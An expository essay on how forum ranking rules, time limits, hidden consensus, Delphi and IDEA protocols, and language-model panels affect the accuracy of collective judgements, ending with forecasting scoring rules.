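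Stack Exchange rewards late answers more directly. Members earn its "Necromancer" badge when they answer a question more than 60 days after it was asked and their answer reaches a score of five. The badge gives people a reason to write late answers but doesn't move those answers up the page.

### Support that builds while people hold it

In conviction voting, which some online communities use to decide how to spend a shared fund, members place their support behind proposals and can move it at any time. At regular intervals, each proposal's total changes to

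$$C_t = a\,C_{t-1} + S_t$$

where $C_{t-1}$ is the old total, $S_t$ is the current support and $a$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the total changes once a day and $a = 0.9$. If 100 people support one proposal for a day and then leave, its total starts at 100 and falls to 90 and then 81. If 30 people support another proposal and stay, its total goes from 30 to 57 to 81.3, so it is ahead on the third day.

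With steady support $S$, a proposal's total approaches but never exceeds $S/(1-a)$, which limits the lead an early proposal can build. If $a = 0.9$, a proposal with 20 steady supporters can't get above 200, and a new one with 30 supporters passes it within 11 days. Without decay, a proposal that had held 20 supporters for 50 days would have a total of 1,000, and the new one would need 100 days to catch up.

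The formula can't distinguish conviction from neglect, because it counts a member who supports a proposal and never logs in again the same as one who reconsiders it every morning. Older proposals have also had more time to collect inactive supporters. Even when supporters do keep reconsidering a proposal and still back it, their persistence doesn't prove they are right.

### Editors' choices and citizens' proposals

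A site can also let editors choose which comments appear first. In *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) studied 1.2 million comments on the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*'s website, where staff and volunteers pin a few comments to the top of each discussion. They estimated how a comment's features related to its chances of being pinned and to the votes it received.

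Editors preferred longer comments with a more varied vocabulary, but they also strongly preferred early ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in the delay before posting (on a logarithmic scale) went with about 70% lower odds of selection. Later comments received fewer upvotes, but their downvotes fell by a slightly larger proportion, so the ratio of upvotes to downvotes rose by about 3% for the same increase in delay. Ranking by the share of upvotes would therefore slightly favour later comments on this site, whereas relying on editors' choices would not. These are correlations, and editors may have stopped checking a discussion after the first few hours.

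Böwing and Gildersleve also re-sorted the comments under 66 different rules to see which kinds of comment each put first. The newspaper's default, which shows pinned comments and then the newest, was close to random order on relevance, tone, vocabulary and reading level. Readers had written and voted under the newspaper's existing system and might have behaved differently under another, so the re-sorting doesn't show how each rule would work in practice.

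The choice of order may matter even more on platforms where citizens propose policies to their governments. In *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, Janssens and Van De Putte (2026) looked at 19 consultations on these platforms and found a median of 628 proposals per consultation, far more than most people would read. They object to sorting by date because it encourages people to time their posts for the best position. Random order avoids that, but it also prevents supporters from moving a good proposal up the list.

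Janssens and Van De Putte object to sorting by approvals because one large group can fill the top of the list. Suppose 45 people approve one set of ten proposals, 35 approve a second set and 20 approve a third. Sorting by approvals puts all ten of the largest group's proposals first. Janssens and Van De Putte prefer a rule that gives as many people as possible something they approve near the top, so the first three places go to one proposal from each set. A late proposal can then rise by appealing to people whose views are missing from the top of the list, even if earlier proposals have more approvals. They prefer this rule because it gives minorities a hearing, and they don't think the quality of decisions is a reason to prefer it.

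They also write that there has been no systematic experimental work on the design of sorting methods. That may be true of the platforms they study, but it is too strong a claim about online discussion generally. The Facebook experiment randomly assigned millions of people to one of two orders, and Burghardt and colleagues randomised the order of answers. Neither study checked whether the top contributions were correct. A programming forum could check this by randomly assigning ranking rules to questions, running the code in each top answer after a day and again after a month, and counting how often it works.

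## Giving people and models more time to think

Ranking rules that protect late contributions are useful only if the extra time makes contributions better. On a forum, time also brings new information and other people's answers. To test whether time itself improves judgement, researchers have to give people the same question and information, and vary only how long they have.

### Judging headlines in seven seconds

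In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed each of 1,012 online workers 16 political headlines from social media, half of them true and half false, and asked whether each headline accurately described a real event. One group answered once and took as long as they liked. The other group answered twice. They had seven seconds for the first answer, about as long as it takes to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while answering, which left them little attention for thinking. Then they saw the headline again and answered with no deadline or dots to remember.

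People believed fewer false headlines when they answered freely, while their belief in true headlines barely changed. They more readily believed headlines that suited their party, but this gap was the same with or without the extra thought. Some psychologists had predicted that extra thought would instead make people more partisan, because they would use it to defend their own side.

The result is slightly different when the hurried answers are compared with the unhurried group's. Hurried people were less likely to believe true headlines that went against their politics, so more time helped people judge some true headlines too.

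This is causal evidence about accuracy. But people gave their first answers under both a deadline and a memory task, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the deadline alone. The seven-second deadline also gave them much less time than most people would choose to take. The experiment shows that rushing people makes their judgement worse, but not that giving them more time than they want would improve it.

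People who first answered in a hurry also ended up less accurate than people who answered only once, at leisure, on headlines that were neutral or went against their politics. A site that collects instant votes and lets people change them later may therefore get worse judgements than one that waits before asking for votes.

### Four minutes to write a comment

*Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) tests longer periods. In its first study, 100 people each had between one and five minutes to write a comment of at least 30 words about the four-day working week. The page hid the "submit" button until the last ten seconds and sent the comment automatically when time ran out. Two coders counted the distinct arguments and perspectives in each comment.

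| Time allowed | Words | Arguments | Perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 31 | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| 2 minutes | 47 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| 3 minutes | 71 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| 4 minutes | 74 | 3.39 | 3.44 |
| 5 minutes | 77 | 3.35 | 3.25 |

The researchers call four minutes the best duration, and 61% of the people given that long thought it was just right. But with about 20 people in each group, the differences between three, four and five minutes were too small to distinguish from chance. The study shows only that one minute is too short. Even that may reflect typing time more than thinking time, since the limit included reading the question and writing the comment, and people with one minute barely reached the minimum length. With no timer, people in an earlier trial took about three minutes on average.

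The second study gave 72 other people one of four nudges: a fixed period of three and a half minutes, a prompt to pause and review their comment after writing it, a comparison of their time with an average of three and a half minutes, or an alert message. The four groups produced comments of similar quality. People rated the review prompt 4.6 out of 5 for helping them reflect, compared with 3.7 to 3.8 for the other three. Every group had a nudge, so the study can't show whether any of them worked better than none, and neither study measures accuracy.

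### Forecasters who took longer

Forecasts have right answers. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012.

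In the second year, the researchers recorded how long each person looked at a question before making a forecast. People who took longer tended to be more accurate (the correlation between time and forecast error was −0.30). Time was more strongly linked to accuracy than intelligence or political knowledge was (−0.22 for each), but less strongly than how often people updated their forecasts. After adjusting for all of these, and for training, teamwork, open-mindedness and the number of questions each person attempted, the link with time shrank to −0.13.

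The paper gives these people's average time as 3.6 minutes in one place and 3.6 seconds in another, so it is unclear how long they took.

Forecasters chose how much time to take, so the correlation has several possible explanations. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work in teams or alone, and those in teams took longer and forecast better. But team members may have spent some of that time reading each other's arguments, and the information might have helped them more than the time did. The researchers also suggest that people who know more about politics may enjoy forecasting more and so put more effort into it. Adjusting for test scores removes only the part of this effect that the tests can measure.

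People who took longer also attempted fewer questions. They may have picked the ones they knew most about, which would make them look more accurate even if the extra time didn't help. A tournament could test whether it helps by making randomly chosen forecasters wait a few minutes between opening a question and entering a forecast.

### Slow mode

Some forums already have a slow mode, in which a moderator limits each person to one post in a given topic per set period, such as 15 minutes or an hour. *Inviting community feedback on "Slow Mode"*, a discussion on the forum of the website Boing Boing, lists the aims as slowing the pace, letting everyone be heard and encouraging thoughtful posts.

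Moderators there mostly used it for a narrower purpose, turning it on at night so that one angry member couldn't take over a discussion while no moderator was awake. One moderator described a person posting 40-odd times. Another, who had used it twice for an hour each time, thought both conversations improved because other people joined in. Some members found an hour too long, since the discussion had moved on by the time they could post again. Others worried that it would silence an expert who was answering many people's questions.

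This is only testimony from people who use the forum, and there appears to be no controlled trial of slow mode. The nearest evidence is *Queueing for Civility* (2025), which asked users how they felt about a queue that held posts back before publishing them. About 42% of those who described themselves as calm, and the same share of those who said they were happy, thought the delay helped discussion. Everyone who felt frustrated, the group a cooling-off period is meant for, thought it was harmful.

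Slow mode also makes people wait only after they post, so a member's first angry reply can still go up immediately. An hour's wait before they can post again may make people more careful, but only if they know about it before they post. On Boing Boing, the notice sat below the last post in the topic, and one member saw it only after being blocked.

### How much reasoning helps a language model

A language model can do more computation by writing more text before it answers, but a delay alone doesn't help it. Reasoning models are trained to write out their working first. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which scores on competition maths rose steadily as a model used more computation.

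How much reasoning helps depends on the task. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested small open models with and without reasoning on questions that include pictures. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 26.2% to 52.8% and two others' by 9.6 points each. On AI2D, which tests whether models understand diagrams, none of the five models in the main comparison gained more than 1.2 points.

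Caldarella and colleagues also looked at what happens after a model finds the right answer. They cut off each piece of reasoning after every line and forced the model to answer from what it had written so far. Models often had the right answer within the first few lines, or before writing anything, but kept going and sometimes ended with a wrong one. If the model that scored 52.8% on MathVerse had always stopped at its first correct answer, it would have scored 68.5%.

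No real system could stop this way, because it would need to know the correct answer already. The method also gives the model credit for lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in ten independent attempts 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing isn't the main explanation, because models lost a correct answer more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. Even so, the 68.5% is an upper limit. Simple rules for stopping early cut a lot of redundant text but didn't prevent models from abandoning right answers.

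Other researchers have tried to find the point where extra reasoning starts to hurt. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts it at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones, though the numbers will differ between models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes accuracy rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer. It adds that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones.

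Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, so that last pattern doesn't show that length causes errors. Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem, and *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces* cites a 2025 finding that the shortest attempt is often more reliable than the longest. But a model may write more because an attempt has already gone wrong. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes research in which most of the extra length came from models revising their own work. If errors lead to the extra length, then length is a useful warning sign, but forcing the model to write less might not fix the errors.

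Most of these tests use maths or other questions with definite answers. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tried management decisions instead, using 30 scenarios to test for six biases. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias, and seven models chose an option on a numbered scale. The bias score was

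$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average choices in the neutral and the biased version, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually show. If a high anchor moves the average choice from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases in any model, and reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. Telling models to repeat every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but with so few scenarios this could still be chance (p = 0.057).

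Kraishan's test covers only fairly short reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 could use up to 8,192 tokens but averaged 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 whatever the limit. A platform that asks a model to "think longer" should therefore check how much the model wrote.

### Rewarding the appearance of effort

Readers can't easily see how much thought went into an answer, so they may judge it by signs of effort, such as its length or how it appears on the screen. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied votes on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers to the same question. When a model had already answered a question, the site randomly either reused the old answer or generated a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while reused answers appeared all at once.

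Visitors saw 265 texts in two versions, one that appeared gradually and one that appeared all at once. The gradual versions won 57% of their decisive votes, and the instant versions won 29%. Voters also called the instant versions superficial or incorrect more often, although the words were identical. They may have thought less work went into the instant versions, or they may have found gradual text easier to follow.

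Answers delayed by busy servers won no more votes than usual. Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Visitors who waited longer were also less likely to ask a second question.

If AI judges favour longer answers, padding an answer can win it votes. Estimates of this bias differ, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) finds that AI judges favoured longer answers 4.7 percentage points more often than people did, on average. When people called two answers equal but the judge picked one, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. The bias was largest in GPT-4o-mini, at 11.3 points, while two small models favoured length slightly less than people did.

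In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no length bias. Across 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded about 0.01. They warn that they used only one set of instructions and turned off the judges' reasoning. Their measure also doesn't hold quality constant. If a longer answer contains more useful information, a fair judge should sometimes prefer it.

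Padding an answer on purpose separates the effect of length from that of quality. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long but no better. The bias score, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter answers. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut off, so they could recognise when extra length was useful. Formatting mattered even more. Four of the five strongly favoured answers with headings, bold text and lists over plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76.

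A test that pads only the worse of two answers can miss a bias against length, because a judge with that bias will still pick the better answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore also padded the better answer when they tested 15 AI judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A judge that changes its verdict after the better answer is padded isn't always mistaken. Both answers in each of these pairs were meant to be correct, and one was better mainly because it was clearer, so padding it may remove its advantage.

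### Correcting for length

A ranking can correct for length after the votes are in. In a simple version, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,\Delta L)$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers, $\Delta L$ is how much longer A is, $\gamma$ is the effect of length on voters, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The site estimates all of these from the votes, then ranks models by $\theta$ alone. If two models are equally strong and $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.4$, the longer answer wins about 60% of the time, but the corrected ranking treats the models as equal.

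*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 correction for answer length in AI judges' scores. It made scores harder to raise by padding and brought them closer to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. But those votes also depend on style. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, tried controlling for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. According to Arena's account, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

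These corrections can remove quality along with the padding. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers to legal questions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Long answers weren't necessary for accuracy, since GPT-5.5 came second with answers of about 990 words and the experts' reference answers averaged 536. A correction based on votes can't distinguish an answer that is longer because it covers more of the law from one that is longer because it repeats itself.

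*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether correcting for length bias makes reward models, which score answers while another model is being trained, more accurate. It removes the signal for length inside each reward model, then measures how often the model scores a correct solution to a school maths problem higher than an incorrect one. AllenAI-Llama-8B had been scoring long solutions too low. With the signal removed, its accuracy when the correct solution was long rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy when the correct solution was short barely changed. DeBERTa, an older model, had the opposite bias and picked long correct solutions 83.7% of the time. Removing the length signal lowered that to 46.6%, slightly below chance.

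## Answering independently before seeing what others think

People who take longer to answer often see other people's answers first. That can help them, because the others may know something they don't. But if they just copy those answers, the group never learns what they knew, and its combined answer can get worse even as each person's own answer improves.

### Why copying loses information

Averaging reduces separate errors but not shared ones, and a short formula shows how much the shared part matters. Suppose $n$ people make estimates that are right on average, each with variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared error), and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of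 the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding people shrinks $(1-\rho)/n$ but doesn't change the correlation $\rho$. Suppose 25 people guess the age of a building, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 years. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average is 2 years. If the correlation is 0.3, it is 5.7 years, about the same as for three people with unrelated errors. Even a million people couldn't get it below 5.4.

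Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias in the crowd as a whole, such as the tendency to underestimate large quantities. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) report in *Crowd control* that, in earlier research, showing people randomly chosen estimates from others didn't correct this tendency.

Seeing other people's answers doesn't always make the average less accurate. Suppose the true value is 100, Ann guesses 80 and Ben guesses 130, so their average is 105. If each then moves halfway towards the average, both get closer to the truth and the average stays at 105. Suppose instead that Ann answers first, and Ben sees her guess and moves halfway towards it, to 105. Ben is now off by 5 instead of 30, but the average drops to 92.5, which is further from the truth. Ann's original guess now has three times the weight of Ben's in the average, just because she went first.

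An identity called the diversity prediction theorem shows how individuals can improve while the group gets worse. For estimates $x_i$ and a true value $T$,

$$(\bar x - T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2$$

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. When Ben copies Ann, the average individual error falls from 650 to 212.5, but diversity falls even more, from 625 to 156.25. The group's squared error therefore rises from 25 to 56.25.

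### Hidden periods, Delphi and IDEA

Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot copying the community prediction on every question would have won its Trade Signal Tournament, taking about 15% of the prize money and contributing nothing. In November 2021 the site therefore added a hidden period to its tournaments. For a set time after a question opens, forecasters can't see the community's median and have to work out their own probabilities. The site then reveals the median, and everyone can keep updating until the question closes.

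Prizes depended partly on coverage, the share of time a forecaster had a forecast in place. In every tournament up to April 2022 that had a hidden period, only that period counted towards coverage. In Metaculus's example, with $1,000 in prizes, a bot that waits for the median and copies it wins $68 if coverage is measured over the whole question, and nothing if it is measured over only the hidden period.

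A cleverer bot could enter 50% at the start and copy the median later. Using data from two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have left this bot in the bottom half of the rankings. Metaculus could hide the median throughout, but it also wants to give the public a useful forecast while the question is open.

These calculations are about who wins prizes, so they don't show whether a hidden period makes the community prediction more accurate. Forecasters can still copy the median once it is visible. Because the community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, copied updates may gradually outweigh the independent ones.

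The Delphi method, which began at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s, keeps people apart for longer. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Experts read the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of where the experts agree and disagree and why some estimates are unusually high or low. The experts revise their estimates privately, and the rounds continue until the estimates converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

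Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to a famous colleague. The stopping rule is riskier, because people's estimates can converge without getting more accurate.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that doesn't require experts to agree. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate, usually with the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. The experts then see one another's anonymous figures and discuss them with a facilitator, comparing evidence and checking whether they have read the question differently. Finally, each gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, for which there is little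 historical data.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of discussion helps. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites two studies in which discussion improved experts' calibration even when they all had the same background material. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is only part of accuracy, because a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every event the same average probability, without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

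### When seeing other answers hurts

At a university open day, a researcher named King asked 82 people to guess the number of sweets in a jar. Their median guess was 751, and the true number was 752, according to National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*. Other groups first saw the previous guess, a random earlier guess or the average of all earlier guesses. Their medians ranged from 882 to 1,109. This was only one jar, and a median that close takes some luck, but information about earlier guesses clearly pushed people's own guesses up.

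*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes a more controlled test with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and neither for the rest. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

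When students saw others' estimates, their own converged and they grew more confident. The true answer moved towards the edge of the group's range of estimates, so anyone relying on that range would have been more likely to miss it. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because influence didn't make the group's central estimate worse. The group's error fell slightly, though not significantly, and it fell more when students saw the average. Most students had guessed too low and a few far too high, so the average was higher than most guesses, and moving towards it often brought students closer to the truth.

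The best evidence of harm comes from Estimize, a website where professionals, amateurs and students forecast companies' earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) first compared forecasts by people who had looked at the page of existing forecasts with those by people who hadn't. Looking was associated with more accurate individual forecasts but a less accurate consensus. People with little information of their own may be more likely to look, so the researchers also ran an experiment with the site in 2015. They hid the existing forecasts for randomly chosen companies from randomly chosen users.

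Here too, users who could see the other forecasts were more accurate individually, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of matched non-blind forecasts. The site then showed the blind forecasters what others had predicted and let them revise. In a pilot with 13 companies, the original blind consensus beat the revised one in ten cases, lost in two and tied in one.

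In November 2015, Estimize began hiding the consensus from all its forecasters, and its consensus was more accurate over the following year. Other things may have changed that year, so this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Even before that, the consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time, according to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019).

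Da and Huang also found that the users whose forecasts others looked at most were no more accurate than anyone else. When these users forecast above or below the current consensus, later forecasters tended to follow them, so the most-viewed users' early mistakes stayed in the final average.

### When it helps

In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six people estimated proportions and then revised their answers after seeing other people's. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8. But as on Estimize, individual answers can improve without the group's average answer improving.

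*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that seeing other people's answers could make the group's average itself more accurate. People in networks of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered alone and then revised twice. In one kind of network, everyone had the same number of connections, and each person saw the average answer of four others. The error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with improvement in 12 of 13 trials. In control groups, where people revised without seeing any other answers, the error barely changed (0.69 to 0.68).

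The average improved because people with worse first answers tended to change them more, even after accounting for how far those answers were from the ones they saw. Accurate people changed their answers less and so had more influence on the group, although nobody knew who was accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this pattern by relying more on people who resist influence.

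In the other kind of network, one randomly chosen person was at the centre and everyone else saw only that person's answer. If the central person's guess was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. If it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. People who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on another, so a group couldn't have used its members' past answers to pick a reliable centre. The first answer on a forum page can have a similar influence, since later writers all see it.

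But equal influence isn't always better. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups did better with similar influence among members when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their average, but with more concentrated influence when most people guessed low and a few guessed wildly high. A few very high guesses can move a plain average far from the truth. Giving one random person extra weight usually brings it closer, because that person probably didn't make one of those guesses.

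A group can often deal with wild guesses more simply by changing how it averages them, without anyone seeing anyone else's answer. In the Zurich experiment, the plain average of first guesses about the number of murders was 838, when the true figure was 198. Averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting back gave 174.

### A Delphi panel made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi system replaces the experts and the facilitator with language models. For questions about cybersecurity, five copies of one model each receive a different persona: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy reads the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the figures and the main arguments for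 higher and lower values. The five copies then revise their estimates, and the system takes the mean or median.

Nobody knows the right answers to the questions the system is meant for, such as how likely a certain kind of attack is to succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz checked the system indirectly in several ways. In one check, they took published scores of AI agents on three tests of hacking skill, hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. This check used a single round with no summary or revision, so it tested the models' estimates but not the Delphi method.

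Removing the names and descriptions of the agents and tests made the estimates much worse, which shows that the panel was using that information. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, this time with two rounds. In one, about AI-assisted malware, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5.0 points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. On sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about half the human experts'. These comparisons measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

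The repeat of a ransomware study shows how five copies of a model can make the same mistake. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay when they do ($550,000). The question was about the amount, but four of the five personas on each model's panel started by multiplying the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording clearer, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Changing the persona evidently doesn't much change how a model reads a question, so the panel's errors stay correlated. In the malware study, replacing all five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results by only 2 or 3 points on average.

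In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points. The difference between models, whose panels never saw each other's answers, was still 4.4. So near-unanimity on one model's panel didn't mean another model would agree. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models, not from the final spread.

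### Sharing forecasts between models

Schneider and Schramm tested whether exchanging forecasts makes language models more accurate. They used 202 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all trained on data from before the questions were published. They worked in groups of three, either one of each model or three copies of the same one. Each model first made a private forecast with reasons, then read all three forecasts and their reasons and made a new one. The group's forecast was the median.

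The researchers also varied what the models knew. They had Gemini condense forecasters' comments on Metaculus into three separate pieces of information for each question. In some groups every model received all three pieces, and in others each model received a different one.

The table gives each condition's average log loss, a penalty that grows as a forecast gives less probability to what actually happened.

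| Group | Information | Before exchange | After exchange | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Exchanging forecasts helped the mixed groups by about 4%, which is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 61% to 62%. The improvement was about the same whether the models shared all the information or had it divided among them, but it was statistically significant only when they shared it, because the results varied more from question to question when the information was divided. Even the significant result is fragile, because Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without adjusting for the number of tests, and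 a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

The copies didn't improve. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies make similar errors, so they may learn little from reading each other's forecasts. The paper describes the sample of copies both as 606 groups and as about 67 questions for each model, so it is hard to say how large an effect this part of the study could have missed.

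Models that received some or all of the information were not significantly more accurate in their private forecasts than models that received none, so the study couldn't show whether models benefit from pooling different facts.

Mixing models may have mattered at least as much as the exchange. Before any exchange, the mixed groups' log loss was 0.024 lower than the copies' with shared information and 0.042 lower with divided information. The paper doesn't test this difference, but it follows from the averaging formula if different models' errors are less correlated than copies' errors. The exchange also doubled the number of forecasts each group made. An equal-budget comparison would use two private forecasts from each model and take the median of all six.

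### Following individual claims

A group's final estimate doesn't show what information the group lost while reaching it. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual claims through discussions among five copies of GPT-4o-mini, each with its own persona. The copies discussed 40 short news items under several procedures, including free discussion, Delphi, and brainwriting, where agents pass ideas along a chain instead of sharing them with the whole group. Another model split each statement into single claims and matched claims with the same meaning.

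| Procedure | Agreement on claims (0 to 1) | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.37 | 13.5 |
| Delphi, basic structure | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| Delphi, full rules | 0.28 | 14.9 |
| Brainwriting, basic structure | 0.30 | 14.3 |
| Brainwriting, full rules | 0.17 | 18.2 |

In the basic versions, which keep only the pattern of who sees what, Delphi and two other methods that repeatedly pool everyone's contributions produced more agreement and fewer distinct claims than brainwriting. Agreement among the agents started at about 0.36 under either pattern. By the end of the discussion, it had risen to 0.63 on average with pooling and fallen to 0.29 with brainwriting.

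Adding each method's full rules reversed part of this effect. Delphi then produced less agreement and more distinct claims than free discussion, but the agents also kept less of the original news item. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agents had limited space to write, so new details replaced some of the original facts.

Keeping more distinct claims is useful only if enough of them are true, and the study doesn't measure that. Under every procedure, about 90% of the claims went beyond the news item the agents had received, so brainwriting may have preserved more invented claims along with more information.

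## How forecasting platforms score predictions over time

Forecasting platforms score people by comparing their predictions with what happened. The most obvious rule, scoring people by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. An honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80, because the die usually lands on another number.

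A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters expect the best score by stating the probability they believe. The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is one example. If a forecaster believes an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$, the expected log score is

$$S(p) = q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of the expected score, $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, is positive when $p$ is below $q$ and negative when $p$ is above it, so the expected score is highest at $p = q$. In the die example, a forecast of 17% now averages −0.45 and a forecast of 5% averages −0.54.

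The Brier score is also proper, but Metaculus prefers the log score because it is more sensitive at the extremes. If someone raises a forecast from 99% to 99.9% and the event doesn't happen, their log score falls by 2.3, while their Brier score barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998.

### Baseline and peer scores

Metaculus rescales the log score in two ways. The baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question it is

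$$100\,(1 + \log_2 p)$$

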